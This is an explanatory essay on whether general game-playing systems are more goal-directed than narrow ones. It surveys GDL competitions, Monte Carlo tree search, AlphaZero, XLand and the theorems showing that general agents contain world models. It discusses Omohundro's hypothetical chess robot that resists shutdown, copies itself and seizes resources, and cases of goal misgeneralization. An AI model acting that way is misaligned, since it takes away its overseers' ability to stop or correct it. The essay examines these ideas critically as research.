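# Does competence across arbitrary games bring more goal-directed agency?

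## General game players, narrow players and what goal-directed agency means

General game playing is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play games their designers never prepared them for. Most famous game programs were instead built for particular games. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, could play only chess. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credit the win to a chess search engine on a single chip, massive parallelism, a complex function for evaluating positions and a database of grandmaster games, among other things, but little of this would help a program play checkers.

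An entrant in a general game playing competition starts with far less. A server sends it the formal rules of a game, possibly one nobody has played before, and play begins a minute or two later. By then the programmers can no longer help, so the program has to analyze the game itself.

A *narrow player* is a system built or trained for one game, like Deep Blue. A *general game player* can play games it was not designed for, given their rules, a goal or only the chance to interact. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call goal-directedness a key aspect of agency and a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. Whether general players are more goal-directed than narrow ones depends on what "general" and "goal" mean, and each word has several meanings.

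### Games and players

Formally, a game has six parts. It has a set of states, one of which is the starting position, and a set of roles, such as white and black. A legality relation lists the moves open to each role in each state. An update rule takes the current state and everyone's moves and returns the next state. Some states are end states, and a goal relation gives each role a value there, usually from 0 to 100. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (2026) writes the update rule as *u*(*A*, *S*), the state that follows when the players make the joint move *A* in state *S*. The legality relation *l* contains (*p*, *a*, *S*) if player *p* may play *a* in *S*, and the goal relation *g* contains (*p*, *v*, *S*) if *S* is worth *v* to *p*.

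In tic-tac-toe, a state consists of the contents of the nine cells and whose turn it is, which gives about 5,000 states. A line of crosses is worth 100 to one player and 0 to the other, and a full board without a line is worth 50 to each. The definition doesn't require one side's gain to be the other's loss, so the same format covers single-player puzzles and cooperative games.

The "goal value" here is a property of the game. A program that picks moves at random also scores 100 when it happens to complete a line, but we wouldn't say it was trying to.

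An agent's *policy* maps what it has observed to what it does next. *Reward* is a number that scores how well the agent is doing, and in board games it often comes only at the end. A *world model* is a representation that predicts the result of each action. A program that has the rules already has a perfect world model, because the update rule is one. Other systems have to learn a world model or act without one.

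An agent's reward and its goal are different things, though easy to confuse. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's XLand, a vast family of games in simulated 3D rooms. A player earns a reward of 1 at every time step in which its goal holds. The agent observes its goal but never its reward. The reward shapes the policy during training and plays no part in choosing the agent's actions once training ends.

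### Four kinds of generality

Calling a system "general" can mean at least four different things. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions, sorting systems by what they reuse from game to game and what work each new game still requires.

The oldest kind of general game player is a program that reads a game's rules, turns them into a simulator, and looks ahead for good moves. No person adapts the program to each game.

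AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, is general in another sense. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same learning algorithm, network architecture and settings for all three games, except for exploration noise, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. But they trained a separate instance for each game, for 700,000 steps from a random start, so each trained player can play only one game. AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations and concentrates on those that have scored well, and a neural network guides the search. *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that people had to design the network's input and output layers by hand for each game, whereas rule-reading programs generate the equivalent from the game's description.

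The XLand agent is a neural network that plays many games with the same weights. Its goals combine yes-or-no facts about the room, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere", and a goal may include several alternative combinations. It is a *goal-conditioned agent*, meaning that it receives its goal as an input and acts differently when that input changes. After training on 700,000 other games, it could play Capture the Flag, which it had not trained on. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a network that also uses one set of weights across many environments, where it follows human instructions.

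Some networks of this sort, however, don't take a goal. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model trained to imitate the players in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The model is broader than almost any earlier game-playing system, and it transfers to unseen games, with task success rates up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained from scratch. But it takes no language instruction, as Luo and colleagues point out, and it has no other input for specifying a goal. It reproduces what players tend to do in similar scenes.

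The most recent approach is to apply a language model to games, changing the text it receives while keeping its weights fixed. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models formal game rules without retraining them. In some runs, they replaced meaningful names such as "capture" with random strings so that the models could not rely on memories of chess instead of reading the rules. The models had to work out next states and legal moves, which tests their world model of the game but not their strategy.

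| Kind of generality | Stays fixed | Changes with each game | How the goal enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads rules and searches | Reasoning and search code | Rules, simulator, search tree | As goal values in the rules |
| One learning algorithm, retrained | Algorithm and most settings | Network weights, input and output layers | Through reward during training |
| One agent trained on many games | Network weights | Observations and, in some systems, the goal | As an input, or only implicitly in the training data |
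| Language model applied to games | Network weights | Text or images, plus any tools | In the prompt, or by inference during play |

Some systems are hybrids. Luo and colleagues describe Code World Models, in which a language model translates written rules into an executable simulator before play starts, and the rest of the system is much like a classical rule-reading program.

### Three questions in one

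"More goal-directed" could mean any of three things, and each calls for its own test.

One is *coherence*, the degree to which a system's actions, across time and repeated trials, fit one goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a graded scale for this. At level 1 a system can restate its goal but is easy to redirect; at level 2 it keeps the goal within one context or over a short horizon; at level 3 it keeps it despite distractors. (The same scheme reserves the word "coherence" for the consistency of a system's reasoning, which is a different property.)

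Another is *instrumental behaviour*, meaning action to gain something useful for many goals, such as options, resources or continued operation. It can be hard to recognise. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk through small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in every run, which was a sensible means to an end. When they removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. This was distraction, but an observer who only counted keys would mistake it for a drive to acquire resources. Even the useful key served only one goal, whereas the worry about AI systems concerns things useful for nearly any goal.

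A game-playing system can fail through incompetence or by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Stooke and colleagues note that earlier game-playing agents kept the same goals in training and testing, and that a change can make them fail catastrophically. A general player that is given its goal for each game might avoid this problem but still fail in other ways, such as misreading the rules. Świechowski and colleagues found language models applying rules that the game did not contain.

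The answers need not agree. A system could hold to one goal with great consistency and never reach for anything beyond the board.

### Why winning more settles little

In his 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah imagines two tic-tac-toe players. One reads the rules and runs minimax, a search for the move with the best guaranteed outcome. The other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically under the normal rules. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table player loses even to weak opponents. For Shah, calling a system goal-directed means predicting that it will do whatever best achieves its goal in new situations.

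One reader objected that some goal-directed process must have filled in the table. Shah agreed, but replied that the goal need not be inside the system. That seems right, and it applies to narrow players generally: engineers or training algorithms can do a great deal of purposeful work to produce a policy that only repeats the results. But the comparison is also a little unfair, because the minimax player takes the rules as input and the table cannot. The reversal therefore partly detects a difference in inputs, and programs that read rules pass this kind of test by construction.

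*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests a more demanding criterion. It says that combining goals with knowledge of the world is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Goals also combine with each other. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can form the single goal of finishing unhurt, and plan for that. Acting on a combined goal is different from blending two ready-made policies, one for each original goal.

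Differences in skill can also confound measurements of goal-directedness. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They asked models to stack blocks after measuring them with a noisy instrument. Models took several measurements when estimating a height was the whole task, but fewer when it was one step in building a tower, so they left some of their ability unused. On a different task, no model was perfect, yet two did about as well as their abilities allowed. A weak player that uses all its abilities can therefore be more goal-directed than a strong player that doesn't. From here on, *goal-directedness* means the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome.

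Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because the same behaviour fits many goals. A tennis player's behaviour might fit the goal of winning the match, winning it by some margin or winning it within a certain time. Games reduce this problem but do not remove it. Their rules set an official goal, so one can at least ask how well a player achieves it. But a chess program that always wins quickly may be pursuing "win" or "win quickly", and only its play in a position where the two conflict would show which.

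### Goals for one match and goals that last

A rule-reading program clears its data when a match ends. The next game may reward what the last one punished, and the program will pursue it just as readily. Its goal is *supplied*, meaning that the program receives it with each match and drops it afterwards. A *standing* goal is one that the system keeps between matches and that still shapes its behaviour whatever the current rules reward.

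The best-known argument about dangerous game players depends on this distinction. Steve Omohundro, in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), warned that a chess robot built without great care would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) shortens the reasoning to the claim that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. The inference is reasonable, but it requires a goal that extends past the present game, a world model that includes the machine and its off switch, and an action that affects the switch. The formal game supplies none of these. Its states are board positions, its moves are chess moves, and its goal values apply only when the game is over, so a program that searches within those rules cannot represent being unplugged.

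A standing goal of scoring well at whatever game it receives may describe such a program's code, but the program does nothing between matches to achieve it, such as seeking out easier games or more computing time. Learned systems are less clear-cut, because training leaves dispositions in the weights that persist when the supplied goal changes. For example, the XLand agent would seek out another player to see what that player was doing, whatever its own goal was. This might be a learned means that serves many goals, or just a habit.

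*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes transient goals, which a system can set aside once it has reached them, from invariant goals, which it must maintain continuously. A self-driving car, for example, has a transient goal of reaching its destination and an invariant goal of obeying safety constraints throughout the trip. A supplied goal can be of either type. Goals also differ in their source. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal stated in the prompt, but language models may also have goals from fine-tuning, such as being helpful or keeping answers short, and a model that skimps on measurements may be pursuing one of those.

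### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Time and computing power are the first things to match, and even careful studies match them only in part. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish a minute per move each, but AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised TPU chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Whether the game pauses while a player thinks can even reverse a ranking. In one set of results that Luo and colleagues report, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 points when the game paused, against about 34 for a much smaller model trained on gameplay. When the game kept running, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.6 and the smaller model 29.5.

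Both players should also get the same information and the same controls. A system has an easier job if it receives a list of legal moves instead of having to find them on the screen, or if it gets demonstrations instead of rules alone. They should face the same degree of novelty too. A new scoring mode is a harder test than a new map, and an entirely new game is harder still. Some agents trained on Atari games failed when only the mode changed.

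Tests of goal-directed agency need a separate control for task difficulty. Arghal and colleagues mirrored, rotated and transposed their grids and swapped start with finish, which changes how a task looks without making it harder, so any drop in the model's performance would have had a cause other than difficulty. Performance did not change significantly. For the same reason, it makes sense to compare general and narrow players who are equally strong at the original game, or to score each player against what its own abilities would allow.

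Training is the hardest thing to hold constant when comparing narrow and general players. AlphaZero and a language model differ in architecture, data, amount of practice and how they are given a goal, so we can learn very little about the effect of breadth by comparing their behaviour. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same network by the same method for the same number of steps, one on a single game and the other on many, and then give both the same changed goal in a form that both can process.

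## The competition record of programs that read the rules

From 2005 to 2016, programs that read rules played each other in an annual public competition. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, credit it with renewing interest in general problem solving after decades of specialist game programs. The developers also published how their programs choose moves, which is useful for studying goals. When a program played badly, we can often trace the blunder to a particular formula. Most of these accounts come from people who built winning programs, but they write frankly about what went wrong.

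The idea is much older. Thielscher, in *General Game Playing in AI Research and Education* (2011), traces it to the French AI pioneer Jacques Pitrat, whose 1960s program could in principle learn any chess-like board game from its rules. In 1992 Barney Pell introduced Metagame, which *Learning to Play* counts among the earliest programs to generate games automatically.

### Tic-tac-toe in the Game Description Language

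Entrants received each game in the Game Description Language, or GDL, a small logic language from Stanford University. GDL fixes the meaning of only a few words. Six of them do most of the work:

| Keyword | What it specifies | In tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| *role* | The players | x and o |
| *init* | What is true at the start | Nine blank cells, x to move |
| *legal* | The moves open to a player | Marking a blank cell on one's own turn |
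| *next* | What is true after a move | The cell holds the player's mark and the turn passes |
| *terminal* | When the game is over | A line of three, or no blank cell left |
| *goal* | What a state is worth to a player, from 0 to 100 | 100 for one's own line, 0 for the opponent's, 50 for a full board without a line |

Two more keywords, *true* and *does*, refer to the current state and to the moves the players have just made. The main legality rule looks like this:

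`(<= (legal ?p (mark ?i ?j)) (true (cell ?i ?j blank)) (true (control ?p)))`

The arrow means "if", and the question marks introduce variables. Player *p* may mark cell (*i*, *j*) if that cell is blank and *p* has the turn. In GDL every player moves at every step, so the other player must also submit a move, and its only legal move is *noop*, which does nothing. The program then derives every fact that follows under *next* and replaces the old state with those facts. A fact is lost unless a rule carries it forward, so the description needs a rule to keep earlier marks on the board.

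Genesereth and Björnsson estimate that the rules of tic-tac-toe take under 50 lines in the Game Description Language (GDL), and that those of chess or checkers take several hundred. A full list of chess positions would have more than 10⁴⁰ entries. The original GDL covers finite games without chance or hidden information, for any number of players. A 2010 extension called GDL-II adds both chance and hidden information.

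Words such as "cell" and "mark" are arbitrary names, and the organisers scrambled them during competitions, so a program can't recognise chess by the word "bishop". Thielscher (2009), in *New Trends in General Game Playing*, illustrates this by rewriting tic-tac-toe in Dutch words, so the fact recording whose turn it is becomes *fiets*, or "bicycle". Świechowski and colleagues later scrambled names in the same game description language to test language models. The goal values are the only guide to what is good for a player. The description doesn't mark the centre square as valuable, so the program has to work that out.

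### From the start message to the last move

A server called the game manager runs each match. It sends every player a start message with the rules, the player's role, the time before play begins (the start clock) and the time allowed for each move (the play clock). The manager then repeatedly requests moves, works out the new state and sends each player the others' moves. When the game reaches a terminal state, the manager ends the match with a stop message.

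Time limits varied widely. In Thielscher's 2009 example, a player has 1,800 seconds to analyse the game and 45 seconds per move, whereas one winning program's developers ran their experiments with ten seconds for each. The manager replaces an illegal move with a random legal one and picks a move for a player that runs out of time. An entrant can therefore affect a match only by submitting a legal move in time.

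### The winners, and what winning measured

Stanford's logic group organised the competition, usually at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). About 10 to 15 programs entered each year. The preliminaries included puzzles, two-player games and games for three or more players, some of them cooperative. The finals were knockout matches between pairs of programs. According to AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2007), each entrant would play about 80 preliminary matches on unseen games, and the winner would receive $10,000. Before the event, entrants would learn only the broad categories of game, such as the number of players or whether a game splits into independent parts.

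| Year | Winner | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Cluneplayer | Jim Clune |
| 2006 | Fluxplayer | Stephan Schiffel, Michael Thielscher |
| 2007, 2008, 2012 | CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson, Hilmar Finnsson |
| 2009, 2010 | Ary | Jean Méhat |
| 2011, 2013 | TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber |
| 2014 | Sancho | Steve Draper, Andrew Rose |
| 2015 | Galvanise | Richard Emslie |
| 2016 | WoodStock | Éric Piette |

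The preliminaries are better evidence of breadth than the championship titles. The 2007 preliminaries lasted four weeks and used more than 40 kinds of game. *CADIAPLAYER* (Björnsson and Finnsson, 2009) reports that in the second half, when the games were somewhat harder, CadiaPlayer won more than 85% of the available points and its closest rivals won well under 70%. Björnsson and Finnsson concede that luck plays a part in a final of only a few games. The later finals were just as short. *Sancho is GGP Champion 2014!* (2014), a post by the program's developers, gives Sancho's three match scores as 2–1, 2–0 and 3–1. The 2–1 win was against Galvanise, which won the title a year later. *Woodstock wins the General Game Playing international competition* (2016), an announcement by the laboratory CRIL, says that the last winner came out of a doctoral thesis there.

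The champion programs also played demonstration matches against people. A human won the first, and the computer had won all the others by 2013. In 2012 CadiaPlayer beat Chris Welty, who took advice from another person. Each match had one program and one human player, so the results show little about how people in general would have done.

They also don't show how a general player compares with a narrow one, since the competition set general players against each other. Generality clearly made programs slower. CadiaPlayer derives legal moves by logical inference, and Finnsson (2012), in *Simulation-Based General Game Playing*, estimates that in the worst case this makes it several orders of magnitude slower than a program written for the game.

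### Mobility as a hand-written instrumental aim

Most interesting games are too large to search to the end, so the early entrants looked some moves ahead and then had to score unfinished positions. A chess engine's programmer can write a scoring function specifically for chess, but the entrants' programmers did not know which games were coming, so they chose quantities that tend to help in many games.

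One was *mobility*, the number of legal moves a player has. A player with few moves has often lost pieces in chess, and has little control of the board in Othello. Another was restricting the opponent's moves. Some programs used *novelty*, a preference for changing the state as much as possible, which can keep a player from getting stuck. But Thielscher points out that throwing away one's own pieces also changes the state.

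These are instrumental aims in the sense defined earlier, because they serve many different goals. Under certain conditions, most goals provably favour keeping options open. In these programs, however, programmers wrote that aim in themselves, so it did not emerge from pursuing goals in many games. The programs' pursuit of mobility is therefore no evidence that breadth produces a drive for options, but it does test how useful such an aim is. Genesereth and Björnsson found that the general heuristics were better than random play but poor in some games.

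A program can also use a game's rules to measure how close a position is to the goal. Fluxplayer allowed the goal condition to be partly true. In tic-tac-toe, "a line of crosses" expands into eight possible lines. A cross in the centre contributes to four of them, a corner to three and an edge to two, so the program can favour the centre before it searches any moves. Distance to a target also affects the score. In another of Thielscher's examples, a piece that has to reach a particular cell contributes 0.082 to the score from six steps away and 0.085 from five.

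Thielscher recommends this method for games that converge on their goal, such as Chinese Checkers, and for games with independent subgoals, such as the sliding 15-puzzle. It could mislead in other games. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a player with two crosses in a row looks close to winning even if the opponent is about to block the third.

### How Cluneplayer gave away the 2006 final

Cluneplayer adjusted its heuristics to each game. During the start clock, it played the new game to estimate how much each quantity mattered, then used those estimates as weights when choosing its moves in the match. This helped it win the first competition.

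The last game of the 2006 final was checkers on a cylindrical board, with its left and right edges joined. As in ordinary checkers, a player who could take a piece had to take it. After its preparation, Cluneplayer gave heavy weight to restricting its opponent's moves.

Forced capture offers a quick way to reduce the opponent's mobility. Suppose the opponent has eight legal moves. If Cluneplayer puts a piece where the opponent can take it, the rule cancels the other moves and may leave only the capture. The opponent's mobility has then fallen from eight to one, so the position scores well on the heavily weighted measure even though Cluneplayer is about to lose a piece. The same calculation can favour similar moves on later turns. Cluneplayer sacrificed pieces, usually with no chance to recapture, and Fluxplayer won the title.

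Genesereth and Björnsson call the weighting method error-prone but do not explain how the weight became so high. A plausible explanation is that in ordinary games of checkers, a side with few moves often has few pieces left, so low mobility would correlate with losing in the practice games. But a search for low mobility also finds ways of producing it that have nothing to do with winning.

This resembles goal misgeneralization, since the program skilfully pursued an aim that had diverged from the intended one. The match is imperfect because Cluneplayer had practised the same game it went on to play, and the change was in how hard it searched for positions with the property it had learned to score highly. The rules also gave it the correct goal throughout, but a search of this type uses the official goal values only when it reaches the end of the game, and the weighted estimate everywhere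 else. Björnsson and Finnsson warn that a learned scoring function can miss something essential in a new game and, in the worst case, lead an agent to pursue the wrong objectives.

A general player seems more exposed to errors in its formula than a narrow one. A programmer writing a checkers player would see it giving away pieces in a few test games and correct the formula. Clune could not do this, because his program received the rules when the match began.

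### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

CadiaPlayer won in 2007. It simulated complete games and used the goal values at the end, rather than a scoring function for unfinished positions. Finnsson divides each simulation into four steps.

It starts with *selection*. The program keeps a tree of positions it has already examined, with the average result of each move. Starting from the current position, it picks the move with the highest value of

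Q + C √(ln N / n)

where Q is the move's average score so far, N is the number of times simulations have visited the position, n is the number of times they have tried this move, and C sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with few trials. A move with no trials at all goes first.

CadiaPlayer used C = 40 with scores from 0 to 100, which is the same as C = 0.4 with scores from 0 to 1. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has an average of 0.6 after 60 trials, and move B has 0.5 after 10 trials, with the other 30 trials spread over weaker moves. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.61, so the values are:

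- Move A: 0.6 + 0.4 × √(4.61 / 60) ≈ 0.71
- Move B: 0.5 + 0.4 × √(4.61 / 10) ≈ 0.77

The program tries B next, despite its lower average, because ten trials are weak evidence. If B keeps averaging 0.5, its bonus shrinks, and the program returns to A after about seven more trials. If B turns out to be good, its average rises and the program keeps trying it.

Once the simulation leaves the stored tree, the *playout* continues to the end of the game, in the simplest version with random moves. Random play is still informative because the player with the better position will win more often in the long run. In the *expansion* step, the program adds one position to the tree, the first it reached outside it. *Back-propagation* then carries the result back up the path, updating the averages. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average, not counting the bonus.

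GDL games need not be zero-sum, so CadiaPlayer keeps a separate tree for each player and models each as trying to raise its own goal value. It also improves on random playouts by favouring moves that have scored well in other positions of the same game. Against a version without that change, it won 89% of games in Breakthrough, a race of pawns across a chessboard, but only about half in Connect Four.

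The selection rule made a large difference. Björnsson and Finnsson compared it with plain simulation, which plays out simulated games with random moves and then chooses the move with the best average result. In 250-game matches at each of eight games, the version with the selection rule and the stored tree won between 77% and 93% of the time. By 2013 almost every program in the field used some version of Monte Carlo tree search.

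### What the simulations miss

Monte Carlo tree search replaces a hand-written proxy for winning with the results of simulated games played to the end. But the simulated players are imperfect, which introduces other errors.

Finnsson describes a fault he calls optimistic moves. In one Breakthrough position, Black can push an advanced pawn to within two steps of the last row, and White must capture it or lose by force. If the simulated White replies at random, it usually misses the capture, so the push looks excellent. With enough simulations, White's search tree settles on the capture and Black's estimate falls, but with too few, Black plays the push and loses the pawn. The program then in effect chooses the best move against an opponent who blunders, which isn't the goal in the rules.

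Averages can also mislead in puzzles, where a move that leads to one perfect solution and many poor outcomes can average lower than a move that leads only to mediocre ones. Since no opponent can interfere, the program can follow the perfect line once it has found it. CadiaPlayer's developers therefore made it choose moves in puzzles by their best simulated score. They also made it remember the whole path to a good solution, and together the two changes raised its average score over five puzzles from 62 to 74.

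Long games cause a different problem, because the program can complete only a few simulations. In Skirmish, a chess-like game of capturing pieces, both sides can keep moving without making progress, so each simulation takes a long time. Stopping early doesn't help much unless the program can score unfinished positions, which requires the scoring functions that simulation had made unnecessary. Finnsson calls the 2007 program hopeless at many chess-like variants compared with programs that used traditional search.

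Programs also overlooked structure in the rules. Organisers sometimes combined two unrelated games into one, with each player moving in both. In double tic-tac-toe, a program must consider 81 first moves if it treats the boards as a single game, but only 18 if it separates them. The gap widens as the program looks further ahead. If one game offers *a* moves per turn and the other *b*, looking *n* moves ahead means searching (*ab*)ⁿ lines of play for the joint game, against *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ for the separate ones. For *a* = 30, *b* = 10 and *n* = 4, that is 8.1 billion against 820,000. Researchers had published methods for splitting such games by 2009, but Genesereth and Björnsson reported in 2013 that nobody had used them effectively in competition.

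Extra thinking time improved the results of ordinary search. When Björnsson and Finnsson gave one of two identical players twice as long to think, it won between 63% and 78% of games, depending on the game and the time limits. They saw no sign of diminishing returns, even in the longest test, which gave one player 40 seconds and the other 20. Both players had the same goal and method, so the losses in these matches reflect how much the weaker player could compute.

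### Faster rule languages and neural networks

GDL lost ground partly because it was slow. In *Regular Games*, Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues (2025) blame the logical inference that every move requires, which makes large games unplayable. Newer languages avoid much of this inference. Ludii has ready-made terms for common game concepts, and Regular Boardgames translates rules into fast C++ code. Miernik and colleagues' own system typically runs 10 to 20 times faster than Ludii.

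Learning played a surprisingly small part in the competition. Thielscher attributes this to programs typically having only about ten minutes to learn a new game, and to games rarely being repeated. AlphaZero's long training for each game would have been impossible on that schedule.

Later researchers tried to combine the two approaches. *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (2021) connected Ludii's library of game descriptions to Polygames, a framework for training networks the way AlphaZero does. *Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing (Student Abstract)* (2023) adapted AlphaZero to train within a short time limit and to use less knowledge from the rules. In hybrids like these, the rules provide the simulator and the goal values, and a trained network evaluates positions, which Cluneplayer had tried to do using mobility and similar quantities.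 The network can still misjudge an unfamiliar position, and the faulty weight is harder to find in a network than in a short list of heuristics.

### A goal for the length of a match

Within a match, these programs are highly coherent. CadiaPlayer's playouts are random, so it may choose different moves in the same position on different runs, but it scores every simulation by the same goal rules.

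However, CadiaPlayer also has a slight preference for quick wins, which is visible in its code. It multiplies a result by 0.999 for each move needed to reach it, because long simulations are less reliable, so a win 50 moves away is worth about 95 points instead of 100.

This coherence doesn't seem to come from breadth. Deep Blue also searched for moves that led to a win, and it played only chess. A program that can play hundreds of games gets its goal from the rules, but its method of pursuing that goal need not be any more goal-directed. Programs did get closer to their official goals when they switched from heuristics to simulation, because they then scored moves by the results of finished games. But that was an improvement in method, and AlphaZero shows that a player trained for a single game can use tree search too.

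These programs searched only within the rules, so they had no way to seek anything outside the game. Even Cluneplayer, whose formula rewarded restricting an opponent, could restrict only the opponent's checkers moves. Mobility meant legal moves on a board, and it stopped mattering when the game ended. Every valid GDL game must end within a fixed number of steps, which *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* calls the game's horizon (nine in tic-tac-toe).

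The goal also did not last beyond the match. CadiaPlayer starts a new process for every game. The closest to an exception is UTexas LARG, a University of Texas program that finished near the top in the early competitions. It could check whether two games were similar enough and, if they were, carry over its estimates of which positions are good. Those estimates might bias its first moves towards whatever the old game had rewarded, but the program used them only as a starting point for learning the new game.

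## What mathematical results say about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have a world model. Programs that read the rules have a perfect one before they make a move, but agents that learn from experience start without one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that these agents could manage without a model by looking at the world instead, which the proof rules out for those that are good at enough different goals.

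Beyond their theorem about what a general agent must know, other theorems describe what such an agent will tend to do. They show that in many environments, the best policy for most goals keeps options open. These results hold for any agent that meets their assumptions, but game players may not meet them.

### A world model recoverable from the policy

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions and can eventually reach any state from any other.

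The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can combine in sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or as alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The agent is goal-conditioned, and in the original theorem it never randomises. Its failure rate δ limits its regret, the gap between the best achievable result and its own. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

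Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can then estimate every P in the environment, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows:

| Goal depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even an agent with a high failure rate must contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. For P = 0.001, at depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.005, five times the probability, so a competent agent can treat a one-in-a-thousand outcome as impossible.

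The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and we want to recover this number from the agent's behaviour. We give it the goal of pressing the button ten times, with the door opening either at most r times or more than r times. The agent must first step left for "at most" or right for "more than", which shows us its choice. We repeat this for each r.

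At r = 6, "more than" has a 65% chance of success and "at most" has 35%. At r = 7, the chances are 38% and 62%. A good agent therefore switches to "at most" at r = 7, which suggests that P is near 0.7. More presses would narrow the estimate. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same place, because it can choose the worse bet only when that bet's chance of success is at least 90% of the better one's.

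The agent's choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely. Since it succeeds almost as often as possible, its judgement must be right, except where the two outcomes are about equally likely. The proof needs good performance only on a small family of bets like these, not on every goal up to depth n.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with goal depth at about the rate in the theorem. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, at least in a very small environment.

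*Myopic* agents, which pursue only immediate outcomes, are an exception. They need to know which action is most likely to produce the state they want next, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues construct a myopic policy that is optimal whatever the value of P, so no procedure could recover P from it.

### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. This version requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets succeeds exactly half the time while knowing nothing about P. No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser always has at least half the best possible chance. The estimates are also less precise. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 201, the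 error bound rises from 0.05 to 0.08.

Cifuentes also proves the theorem for agents that can't see the whole state, including in environments where every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. There is no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually press the button often enough. The agent needs knowledge only for the first step, when it chooses its bet.

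If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal in a world that looks the same everywhere without knowing P. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. Most games limit time or moves, so the extension is less informative about players who face hidden information, such as poker programs, than its title suggests.

Another result by Cifuentes uses simpler goals, each of which can be met by either of two sequences, such as the door opening three times in a row or staying shut five times in a row. These goals are enough to recover the model from agents that don't randomise. The "general" agent in the theorem can therefore be less general than the original version suggested.

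### Knowing the world without a standing goal

The theorem shows that if an agent achieves the goals it receives, its policy contains a model. It does not show that having a model gives an agent goals, or that the agent wants anything between requests.

A strong standing goal could even violate the theorem's assumptions. An agent that liked open doors, for example, would choose "more than r" when "at most r" was clearly the better bet, and its failure rate would rise. The proof relies on an agent that switches aims as soon as the request changes. Such an agent could still have a standing goal, but only if that goal rarely interfered with the test goals.

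The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent chooses. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. Shah's table player from earlier could meet the bound if its table had an entry for every goal and every history, though the table would be absurdly large. We could then recover the world model from it just as we could from a minimax player.

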